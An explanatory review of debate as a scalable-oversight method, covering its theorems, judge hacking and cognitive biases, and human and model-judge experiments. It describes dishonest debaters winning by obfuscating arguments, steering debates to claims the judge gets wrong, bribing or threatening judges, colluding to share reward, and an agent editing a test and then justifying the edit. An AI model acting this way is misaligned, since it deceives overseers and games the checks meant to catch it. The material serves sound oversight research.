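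In this case, the critic could run the Miller–Rabin test in front of the judge. The worry is about arguments where the critic has good reason to be suspicious but can't raise a specific objection. An agent might defend a rewrite of a large program in 500 steps, each of which looks fine. An experienced reviewer may be sure that something is wrong and still lose the debate. The problem seems to occur in practice too, since Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that obfuscation arose naturally in the earlier experiments Barnes reported.

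If such arguments win, lying is no longer harder than refuting a lie. A dishonest proposer can produce such an argument with modest effort, but refuting it might take an honest critic far more computing power than either of them has.

### Writing out the whole argument

One way to avoid the problem is to forbid the proposer from summarising. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, have the proposer write out every step of its argument. The critic points to one step it thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that one. The critic can find an error by going through the steps, which takes about as much work as writing them.

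The formal model represents people's judgement as an "oracle", a black box that answers yes or no to short questions. The debaters have learnt to predict its answers, while the program that runs the debate, called the verifier, sends questions to actual people. The theorem covers any problem that a computer can solve in T steps with the help of the oracle. An honest debater needs time proportional to roughly T log T and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of questions sent to people is constant, however long the argument is.

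This version also requires cross-examination, in which the verifier questions a separate copy of a debater. The copy has not seen the rest of the debate, so it can't adjust its answers to fit. With a language model, this just means leaving the earlier messages out of the prompt.

People disagree, so Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras extend the result to an oracle that answers yes only some of the time. In their example, a model reviews studies of whether caffeine helps college students learn. The proposer leaves out one study and predicts that three-quarters of people would see a clear methodological flaw in it. If the critic objects, human raters look at the study, and the proposer wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

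The guarantee is weaker here. The right side wins with a probability of at least 3/5, which the trainers can raise by repeating the debate. The argument also can't be too sensitive to small changes in people's answers. If shifting each answer's probability by at most a small amount can shift the conclusion's probability by up to K times that amount, the number of human judgements needed grows with K². That number doesn't depend on the argument's length, but even with K = 1, the protocol as printed would require millions of ratings for the disputed step. The figure comes from a proof rather than a practical design, and a version that the three researchers checked in Lean, a program for verifying proofs, uses different constants.

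The theorem also makes two demanding assumptions. The first is that a patient person could check the argument by reading all of it, but a capable model may have good reasons that it can't write down in that form. The second is that the debaters can predict people's judgements very accurately. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras list both as open problems. A coding agent defending its pull request (a proposed set of changes to a program) would have to explain every line in enough detail that the explanation already answered any plausible objection.

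### Letting the critic be uncertain

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, returns to breaking an argument into parts, but the critic no longer has to find the flaw. The proposer divides its claim into subclaims. The critic estimates the probability that each is true and can also state how they depend on one another. The proposer then picks a subclaim and states whether the critic's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. The debate continues on that subclaim, and in the last round the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true.

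This helps, for example, when an argument has ten subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which. The critic says that each subclaim has a 90% chance of being true but that one of the ten is certainly false. This is correct, and it means the whole argument fails. If this is the last round, the proposer can pick any subclaim and say that 90% is too low. It gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false. Its average gain is zero, so it no longer benefits from hiding the flaw from everyone, including itself.

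The main theorem has two parts. First, an honest proposer can win if it knows the answers to its own subclaims and its argument is stable, a condition explained below. Second, for any dishonest proposer, there is a critic that needs not much more computing power than the proposer and can hold down the proposer's average reward. If the conditions hold on nearly all questions and training reaches the right equilibrium, the proposer answers correctly with probability at least 1 − 5ε, where ε is a small number that depends on how often the conditions fail. Trainers could also tell from the proposer's average reward whether training had worked.

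The computation the critic needs includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 64 with two subclaims and over a billion with ten, so arguments have to proceed a few subclaims at a time.

An argument is stable if small errors in its parts have only a small effect on its conclusion. If each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion should have a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong, for some modest number ρ. For example, a claim might be that most of 99 published papers support a statistical method. If 66 are judged to support it, at least 17 of those judgements would have to be wrong for the claim to be false, so ρ is about 4. If the argument is a chain of 99 steps that must all be correct, a single error can make the conclusion wrong, so ρ is 99.

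The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to err, since the protocol can't distinguish correct unstable arguments from incorrect ones. They also think people should distrust an argument that depends on dozens of rough judgements all being right. They suggest using a program to check mathematical proofs, which are chains in which every step must be right. Many justifications for an action weigh several considerations and may well be stable, but some are short chains, such as "The specification changed, the test predates the change, and nothing else uses the old value."

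An earlier version of the paper defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which left an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version includes their correction.

Even if the theorem is correct, it has two limits. It holds only on average over many questions, so the proposer may still do well with wrong answers to some of them. And the critic's winning strategy depends on what the proposer does, so the critic must keep adapting during training. Researchers have since tried to train language models on a version of the protocol.

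### A guarantee for every question

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes both limits for the same class of problems. The proposer again breaks its claim into subclaims, but now it labels each one true or false. If the critic shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, the proposer loses at once. Otherwise the critic picks a subclaim at random, with a higher chance for those that matter more to the conclusion, and the debate continues on that subclaim. After d rounds the judge decides a single small claim.

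With the 99 papers, the critic picks at random one of the 66 that the proposer says support the method. If the overall claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 statements are false, so the critic has about a one-in-four chance of picking a false one, even if it knows nothing about statistics. If the proposer had said that exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the method, one false statement would be enough to reverse the majority, and the critic's chance of picking it could be as low as one in 50. The critic can win by objecting that such an argument is too sensitive to a single error.

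If the answer is wrong, the proposer loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d, for any question and any strategy it uses. If the answer is right and the proposer has a stable argument for it, the proposer always wins by being honest. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other side does. Li and colleagues expect such games to be easier to train, but they report no training runs.

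With ρ = 4 and five rounds, this probability is only 1 in 1,024. To catch a wrong answer 99% of the time, the trainers would have to run the debate about 4,700 times, with a human decision at the end of each. That is still far less work than checking all 99 subclaims at each of five levels, which comes to about 9.5 billion small claims. But the training signal is weak, because a false claim could win 1,023 debates out of 1,024, nearly as many as a true one.

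Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better on such arguments if it treats human judgement as a black box that answers questions one at a time, as all the earlier theory does. A more efficient debate would therefore need either more structure in the argument or some knowledge of how people reach their judgements.

The opponent may also be unnecessary. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras argued for competing debaters partly because the well-known theorems about a single debater and a weak judge fail once a black box is involved. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives single-debater protocols that work with a black box in certain cases, such as when the conclusion still holds even if a small fraction of the black box's answers are wrong. If those cases are common, using an opponent would be one of several ways to check long arguments.

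### When the judge is wrong

Each of these protocols ends with a judgement that the theorem assumes is correct. The version with disagreeing raters allows for noise but not bias. If most raters see a methodological flaw where there is none, the proposer wins by predicting that they will see one.

In the prime-counting game, a single error by the judge can let a false claim win. There are 25 primes below 100, but suppose the judge believes that 91 (7 × 13) is prime and the proposer claims there are 26. The proposer adds one to the count for every range that contains 91 and counts correctly everywhere else. The critic does everything right and follows the error down to 91, but loses because the judge thinks 91 is prime. Even if the judge is right about the other 98 numbers below 100, the proposer wins by making the debate end on 91.

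Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata examine this danger in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), systematic errors by the judge can let a dishonest debater win, and a diverse jury may reduce the risk. Voudouris and colleagues argue that good average performance is not enough, because what matters is how the judge does on the worst claims a debater can reach.

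In an invented example, each juror has a fixed set of small claims, 5% of the total, that they always get wrong. If the jurors' errors are independent, a majority of a three-member jury is wrong about only 0.7% of claims. This leaves a dishonest debater far fewer errors to exploit, though a model trained against the same jury for long enough may find them. If all the jurors share the same blind spots, the figure stays at 5% however many jurors the trainers add. Three copies of one language model would be a poor jury for this reason, and Voudouris and his co-authors predict that majority voting will not correct a bias that most of the jurors share. They leave open whether jurors should discuss the case first, whether confident votes should count for more and whether people and models should sit together. Experimenters have started to test such panels.

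People have biases that a debater could exploit. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes an experiment in which one debater often used an argument designed to appeal to a bias. Judges sided with that debater in 121 of the 196 cases where they explained their verdict in writing. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) raises the possibility that debaters could also bribe or threaten the judge. Bribes and threats work as long as the judge believes them, even if the debater could never carry them out.

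In Hadfield's proposal, the assumption that the judge is correct is easier to accept when the question is what a community regards as good grounds, because the community's considered verdict settles that. But most justifications also contain factual claims, and the community can be wrong about those, just as a judge can wrongly believe that 91 is prime.

### From a theorem to a trained model

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving sketched one based on debate in 2025. It combines theoretical and empirical evidence, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who offer prover-estimator debate as a contribution to the theoretical side, say it still has "a lot more holes to fill". The conditions in the theory papers themselves indicate where many of the holes are. Before any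 of the theorems can tell us something about a trained model, all of the following have to be true:

- The justification breaks down into claims of the kind that the protocol requires, and the debaters know enough to argue about them. A claim about the model's real reason for acting is a difficult case, because the judge seldom has the evidence to settle it.
- The judge decides the final claims correctly, or at least the debaters can't steer the argument towards the ones the judge gets wrong.
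- Training gets close to the best possible play. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that guarantees this. They describe a cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies because they never meet any, and then lose to the first one that starts lying again.
- The debaters are about equally strong and remain opponents. A much stronger proposer could tell lies that the critic can't refute, and two debaters that found a way to share the reward could agree on a false story.
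- The model behaves after training as it did during training, and its users can tolerate some errors. Irving and colleagues do not present debate as a solution to unfamiliar situations, and an average-case guarantee allows a small share of wrong answers. That may be fine for an agent that repairs delivery charges, but not for one whose single mistake could be disastrous.

According to *Can we trust the judge*, a post on the use of cognitive science in debate research, Buhl and her co-authors suggest freezing the proposer and continuing to train only the critic against it, to look for flaws that the judge might miss. If the critic starts winning more often, it may have found real faults in the proposer's arguments, or it may have learnt to fool the judge. To find out which, someone has to check a sample of the critic's objections by a method that doesn't rely on that judge.

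## Experiments in which people judge the debate

The theorems assume that people judge the disputed claim correctly, and experimenters have tested how often they do. In most of these studies, the experimenters assign two debaters opposing answers to a question, one right and one wrong, and measure how often a judge picks the right one. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The debaters are defending an assigned answer rather than justifying their own behaviour.

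### Short debates that did not help

The earliest results were negative. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used questions about stories of around 5,000 words. For each question, hired writers wrote a short argument for the right answer and another for a wrong one, each with up to three quotations from the story. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds per question to pick an answer. They could always scroll through the story, and in some conditions they also saw the writers' material.

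| What the workers saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Story only | 62.5–70.2% |
| Story and quotations | 72.3–74.0% |
| Story, quotations and arguments | 67.7–71.7% |

The ranges reflect different ways of choosing the wrong answer. The quotations helped, but the arguments gave no further help. In a follow-up survey, nearly a quarter of respondents said they distrusted the arguments and ignored them. Workers were also slightly more likely to pick an answer if its argument was longer, although arguments for right and wrong answers were about equally long. Training against such judges would favour long arguments.

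In the group's earlier experiment, the writers had not responded to each other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added a counter-argument to each side, gave judges five minutes, and kept only the better half of the judges from a pilot. These judges were right 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with them and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. The differences were not statistically significant, and they do not suggest a benefit.

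### Hiding the story from the judge

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) did not let judges read the story being debated, but let them question the debaters for as many rounds as they liked. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotation that the software marked as genuine.

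Judges ended the debate by giving a probability for each answer. A judge who gave the right answer probability p after asking for t extra rounds scored log₂(p) − 0.05t. Giving the right answer 80% lost a judge about 0.32 points, while giving it 10% lost about 3.3, so the score penalised confident mistakes heavily. Because each extra round took off 0.05 points, judges had reason to ask for one only if they expected to learn something from it.

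In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judge accuracy was 84% in debate and 74% in consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter. In 52% of the errors in consultancy, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. In 46% of the errors in debate, the honest debater had missed a helpful argument or quotation that a stronger debater might have found. The comparison is imperfect because the team introduced consultancy four months after it started collecting debates. When GPT-4 argued in place of people, debate had no advantage. The team suspected that GPT-4 was not yet good enough at either arguing or deceiving.

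A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) did find an advantage with model debaters. It used GPT-4-Turbo, now several generations old, and again hid the story from the judges. The model drafted 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the one most likely to convince a judge. Software checked every quotation.

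| Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also studied how debaters' persuasiveness affects judge accuracy, which is close to the central worry about rewarding justifications. They compared 20 debaters built from four models, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. More persuasive debaters gained more from defending the right answer, so judge accuracy rose with persuasiveness. In consultancy, by contrast, choosing from more drafts helped consultants with wrong answers more than those with right ones, and judge accuracy fell.

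This is encouraging for debate, but picking the best of 16 drafts is very mild optimisation. The debaters' parameters never changed, so this experiment can't show whether the right answer would keep its advantage if the debaters were trained to persuade the judge.

### Better scrutiny or better evidence?

In the last two experiments, the debaters had read something that the judge had not, an arrangement called information asymmetry. This is a convenient way to simulate a future in which models know more than their supervisors, because the experimenters still know the answers. But it makes the gain hard to interpret, because an opponent may help the judge examine an argument critically or may just supply the quotation that the other side left out. A judge who is given the right passage can answer many questions about a story without weighing arguments.

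The first experiment by Parrish and colleagues supports the view that debate helps judges through its quotations rather than its arguments, because only the quotations raised accuracy. The debates that Michael and colleagues collected contained only 61% as much quoted text as the consultancies, yet their judges did better. The choice of quotations can explain this, since an opposing debater can quote the passages that a consultant arguing for the wrong answer leaves out. A cleaner test would hide the story from the judges and show some of them both debaters' quotations without the arguments. If those judges did as well as the ones who read the whole debate, the arguments would be contributing very little.

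A gain from quotation would help in the case of the agent that edited the delivery-charge test, because the specification corresponds to the hidden story and the critic can quote it. The experiments provide less evidence about disputes in which everyone has read the specification and disagrees about whether it excuses the edit. They provide almost no evidence about whether the agent's justification is faithful, because no shared text records what actually produced the edit.

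A different problem is that the experimenters assign the sides, so in consultancy the model defends the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues describe this as a worst-case version of RLHF. By contrast, if an assistant is right 95% of the time, a judge who always believes it will also be right 95% of the time, which beats every debate result above. Assigning sides also makes it impossible to measure proposal accuracy, because the proposer never chooses what to propose. The studies scored only the judge's final answer, so a debater could defend the right answer with a false claim and still count as a success.

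### Judges who already hold a view

People judging real conduct often have opinions about it already, whereas hardly anyone has an opinion about an obscure science-fiction story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) therefore had people judge factual claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views of the disease and 34 sceptics. The debaters were copies of GPT-4o with reference sources to cite, and each judge gave an answer before and after three rounds of debate.

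Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. Most of the difference between debate and consultancy came from people with mainstream views, who finished at 71.1% after debate and 55.9% after consultancy. Sceptics finished at 69.0% and 64.3%, a gap that could be due to chance. The test for whether the effect differed between the two groups was not significant either, so it would be premature to conclude that debate helps one group more than the other.

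In consultancy, a single model often changed judges' minds even when it was wrong. Consultants with the correct answer persuaded judges who disagreed with them in 75% of cases, while consultants with the wrong answer talked judges out of the correct one in 51% of cases.

Rahman and colleagues also used GPT-4o as the judge. When prompted with the background and beliefs of one of the human participants, it was 78.5% accurate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges and 69.8% for GPT-4o without such a prompt. Telling the debaters who the judge was changed accuracy by only about one percentage point, but these debaters had never been trained to exploit that information.

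### The 2026 experiment

Carro and colleagues ran the most recent study, which also had the most human judges. They recruited about 690 people online and kept the answers of the 507 who passed an attention check and didn't rush. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about and wrote ten pairs of statements on each.

Each topic has a true and a false general belief. For supersonic aircraft, the false belief is that nobody has built a plane that reliably flies faster than sound. The debates are about narrower claims that fit one belief or the other. In one pair, the true claim is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so held back an existing market, while the false claim is that it paid for exploratory research and gave up because the idea wasn't viable.

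Participants first chose between the two general beliefs, which sorted them into "grounded" and "erroneous" judges in roughly equal numbers. They then chose between the narrower statements and gave their confidence from 0 to 100. Next they read a single debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words each, and chose again. Other participants questioned one consultant instead.

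Neither the debaters nor the consultant had a hidden text or verified quotations. The debater arguing for the true statement about supersonic flight cited Concorde's commercial service, while its opponent argued that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist.

| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right beforehand | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
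| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Right afterwards | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |
| Average confidence | 58 → 68 | 57 → 73 |

The improvement after debate is statistically significant. Consultancy changed more minds overall and raised confidence more, but about as many people moved towards the wrong answer as towards the right one, so people ended up no more accurate. Judges would show the same pattern if training rewarded persuasion over accuracy. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) similarly reports that models were equally persuasive when arguing for true and false claims if their listeners were unsure.

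The opponent seems mainly to protect people who are already right. Of those who started out wrong, 35% changed to the right answer after debate and 41% after consultancy. Of those who started out right, 11% changed to the wrong answer after debate and 44% after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues had found a similar pattern with COVID-19 claims. People abandoned a right answer less often after debate than after consultancy, but the rates at which they corrected a wrong one did not clearly differ. If the same holds in training, a critic would be better at stopping the judge from rewarding a false justification than at changing the mind of a judge who already accepts one.

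The size of the effect is uncertain. The debate group happened to start ten points lower, which left it more room to improve, and with groups this small, the gap between the final figures, 57.6% and 48.8%, could arise by chance.

The results are less reassuring when split by the judges' prior beliefs. Grounded judges went from 29 right out of 47 to 33. Erroneous judges went from 9 right out of 45 to 20, a large gain, but 25 still chose the false statement after a capable model had argued for the true one. Neither change is significant by itself. If these judges' verdicts supplied the reward, a policy would earn more on such questions by agreeing with their false belief. The debaters in this experiment didn't know what their judge believed, but a trained policy could learn which beliefs are common.

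Carro and colleagues also tested whether correcting a belief about one claim improves answers to related questions. For instance, some participants read about American policy in the 1970s and then had to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Accuracy on the related questions was 58.4%, close to the 57.6% for the debated claims. They take this as a sign that the benefit transfers, but 58.4% is not significantly above chance.

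Removing the hidden text only partly solved the information problem. Most of the participants presumably knew less about Concorde than Claude Opus 4.5 did, so they may have improved by learning a fact rather than by comparing two arguments. Carro and colleagues think debate may help most when it supplies information that the judge lacks.

### Panels of people

A single judge's false beliefs might matter less on a panel. To estimate the effect of voting, Carro and colleagues grouped people who had separately read the same debate into 72 panels of three afterwards. The majority was right in 43.1% of panels before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's stated confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, and the latter was the highest final accuracy of any arrangement with human judges.

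Some of this follows from Condorcet's jury theorem, since the majority of three independent people who are each right 57.6% of the time is right about 61% of the time. Weighted voting was right in only two more groups out of 72 than simple voting. Stated confidence did track accuracy in a larger pool of people who had read debates, where 75.0% of those who put their confidence at 85 or more were right, compared with 61.3% overall. Trainers could discard the less confident verdicts, but a threshold of 85 would leave them with only 28% of the data.

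Group discussion did not improve accuracy. Other participants read a debate, then discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to contribute. Their accuracy was 63.0% before discussion and 62.2% after, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Unlike the Wason card problem, a question about American aviation policy has no answer that one member could demonstrate to the rest. Pairing one person with two language models, one arguing for each statement, did not significantly improve accuracy either (54.3% to 57.1%).

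### The same debates with models as judges

Carro and colleagues gave the debates to eight language models as well. Without any instruction about what to believe, the models began far ahead of the people, and most gained little or nothing:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
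| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The stronger models probably knew most of the facts from their training data, so they could learn little from a debate. Kenton and others had found similarly mixed results in 2024 for model judges with no text hidden from them. The small models tended to favour whichever argument came first. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27.3% when it came second. Llama's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 42.4%. Trainers can cancel out this bias by running every debate in both orders, but they need to know about a bias to correct it.

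To imitate people with false beliefs, the researchers also wrote prompts that assigned beliefs to the models. Claude Sonnet 4 then behaved quite unlike the human judges. When it was assigned a false belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These figures are hard to interpret because the prompt told the model both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise that perspective if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept its assigned view may just have been following the first instruction.

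Carro and colleagues got the most worrying result from panels of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. They gave a bare majority of each panel one general belief and the rest the opposite one. The copies answered individually, then discussed each debate. In panels of three, copies that ended up in the minority changed their answer about three times as often as those in the majority (25.1% against 8.2%).

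Lone copies changed their answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong. A lone copy with the true belief abandoned the right answer in 25.8% of cases, while one with the false belief switched to the right answer in 17.7%. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. The researchers suggest that the wrong position may be more persuasive in such discussions, or that copies may hold a false belief from a prompt more firmly. The gap may also be due to chance, since the tests on panels of three were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

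Mixed panels showed the opposite pattern. When the seven judges came from several different models and had different demographic profiles, minorities with the true belief gave way in 11.1% of cases and minorities with the false one in 27.8%, a significant reversal. Discussion raised the accuracy of these panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. We can't tell from this design whether the different models or the different profiles were responsible.

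Requiring a unanimous verdict made panels of copies of the same model less accurate. When two of the three copies held the true belief, accuracy fell from 92.6% before the discussion to 81.9% after it. Trainers who replaced one model judge with three copies that had to agree would therefore use more compute for each verdict and could get a less accurate reward.

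## Experiments in which a weaker model judges the debate

Training runs usually use a model as the judge because people are too slow. In one experiment described below, a model judged about 50,000 transcripts on a single question for around $3. A person who spent five minutes on each would need about two years of full-time work. Human ratings also tend to arrive after the policy has changed and no longer produces the outputs that people rated.

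Most of the judges in these experiments are weaker than the debaters, to imitate people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The questions have known answers, so researchers can check every verdict. The researchers don't train the debaters as part of these experiments.

### Debaters that choose their side

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with consultancy on nine tasks. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, now several generations old, and the four judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro. In three tasks, the debaters could quote an article that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, science, common misconceptions and questions about images, the judge had the same information as the debaters.

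Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy on every type of task, but they did not always do better than when they answered alone. When an article was hidden from the judge, debate helped every judge except Gemma, though all of them did best when they could read the article themselves. On the text tasks with nothing hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5 a little, made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made Gemma and Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate.

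The team also read 24 debates that the strongest judge had got wrong. In 11 of the 12 about logic puzzles, the judge made a logical error. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge did not take this into account.

Kenton and colleagues also picked out the cases in which the model was assigned the answer it would have given anyway. That answer was right for 88% of the questions with an article, 84% of the text questions without one and 71% of the questions with images.

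In consultancy, judges accepted the model's answer about equally often whether it was right or wrong. Training depends on the difference between those two rates, so rewarding a model with these verdicts would give it almost no incentive to be correct, even though most of the verdicts were right. In debate, judges were much better at rejecting wrong answers and slightly worse at accepting right ones. On the tasks with an article, judges were still more accurate overall in consultancy. Trainers who chose a method by judge accuracy alone could therefore pick the one that gives the less useful reward.

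### When a critic helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal let the proposer write its own solution and the critic decide whether to agree with it. Both can win, so the debate isn't zero-sum. When a reader of their post *When does debate help a weak judge* objected that the format sounded like "a scaffolded grader", the researchers agreed that it was not adversarial.

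The experiments used 976 programming problems, with solutions scored by hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, a model must infer the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The judge saw everything the debaters saw.

A judge that accepts every answer can have high accuracy when most answers are right, so the researchers used macro-F1 instead. For each class of answer, right and wrong, the F1 score is 2h / (2h + e), where h is the number of answers the judge correctly puts in that class and e is the judge's total number of mistakes. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two scores. If 75 of 100 answers are right, a judge that accepts everything scores 150/175 = 0.86 for the right answers and 0 for the wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.43.

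| Debaters | Judge | Task | Macro-F1, debate compared with consultancy | Verdicts that accepted a wrong answer, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 16.0% → 8.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 18.3% → 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 27.7% → 18.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 13.5% → 13.5% |
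| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 13.3% → 14.9% |

About a quarter of Qwen3.5-122B's solutions were wrong. Its judge accepted roughly six in ten of these wrong solutions when it saw only the proposer's case, and one in three when it also saw the critic's. It rarely rejected correct solutions, and the rate was about the same in both conditions.

Some of the gain in the first row came from the judge's instructions, which were to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to build its own check. Without them, the same judge did better in consultancy, and the gap between debate and consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 7.3. The researchers treat 7.3 as the safer estimate. When they kept the original instructions but used Qwen3.5-122B as the judge too, the gap fell to 3.3 points, because the larger judge could spot more errors by itself.

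### Two conditions for a useful critic

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal propose that debate helps only under two conditions. One is that the critic is better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when the judge reads only the answer. In the two pairings that gained nothing, the critic was slightly worse than the judge in one and 0.7 points better in the other. The debater model was better at checking solutions than at writing them in all five pairings, including these two, so that advantage alone is not enough for debate to help.

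The second condition is that the judge checks the critic's claims instead of summarising them. One programming task was to build a tree whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's program used n, the number of nodes, as the minimum total, but the correct minimum is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge reran the sample inputs and accepted the program. After the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge worked through a three-node tree, found that its total could not be below 5, and rejected the program.

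The gpt-oss judge handled a similar objection badly. The critic pointed out that a program failed when its input was 0. The judge wrote a table that wrongly showed the program handling 0 as a special case, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

The researchers had another model, Claude Opus, review samples of the transcripts. The gpt-oss judge did some checking of its own in 82% of its correct verdicts in consultancy, but in 31% of those in debate. For the weakest Qwen judge, the share fell from 67% to 53%, while for the other three judges it stayed at 88% or above. No person checked Claude Opus's labels, but labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain a fall as large as the one for gpt-oss.

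The researchers present this explanation as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings. The same two pairings failed both conditions, so the data can't show which condition matters more. The three pairings that gained were also the most capable, which could itself explain the gains.

Rebuttals added no measurable benefit. In the three pairings that gained from debate, judges reached the same verdict in 94–99% of cases whether they read the whole debate or only the critic's first message. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second consultant didn't produce the same benefit, so the critic helped by more than giving judges extra text to read. But the theorems rely on successive replies that narrow a dispute to one small claim, and that process seems to have played little part here.

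### Right answers with bad arguments

All the figures above concern answers, not the arguments for them. The researchers left mathematics out of their main experiments because, in pilot debates, the final number did not reliably reflect the quality of the argument. In one case, the proposer reached the right maximum by assuming that a particular sequence was the best one. The whole solution depended on this assumption, but the critic accepted it without proving it. If the reward had been based on the final number, both would have been rewarded.

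A wrong answer key can make a judge's correct decision look like a mistake. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, judges appeared to accept 90% of wrong solutions after debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. The researchers traced much of this to faulty tasks and tests. An automated review flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. In one, the specification includes both the first and last day of a date range, so 1 to 10 January should give ten entries, but the test required nine. Both debaters returned ten, the judge accepted their answers, and the benchmark counted this as a mistake. A coding agent that accurately justified its answer from the specification would lose reward under such a test.

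### What sways a model judge

The percentages below estimate how much a one-sided defence changes Claude Opus 4.5's verdicts. They are calculated from the error rates that Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report for about 120 puzzles.

| What the judge read | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 65% | 41% | about 25 points |
| The answer and the proposer's defence | 96% | 70% | about 26 points |
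| The answer, the defence and the critic | 99% | 47% | about 52 points |

The proposer's defence made the judge much more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. Judge accuracy rose because most of the answers were right, but the gap between the judge's acceptance of right and wrong answers, which training would use, hardly changed. The critic doubled that gap. Even without training, the proposer was quite persuasive to this judge. Other judges have been even easier to persuade. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael says that the model judge in an earlier study believed a lone consultant about 90% of the time.

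The order of the arguments also matters. Kenton and colleagues' judges often favoured one position, as did the small judges that Carro and colleagues tested. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, this bias was greater in debate than in the other conditions.

Length and authorship can also influence verdicts. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal cite a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues in which strong model judges agreed with people's preferences over 80% of the time but tended to favour longer answers and their own outputs. Kenton and colleagues capped each turn at 150 words, partly to limit the effect of length. Their Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5's arguments lower than its general ability would suggest, possibly because they favoured the style of their own model family.

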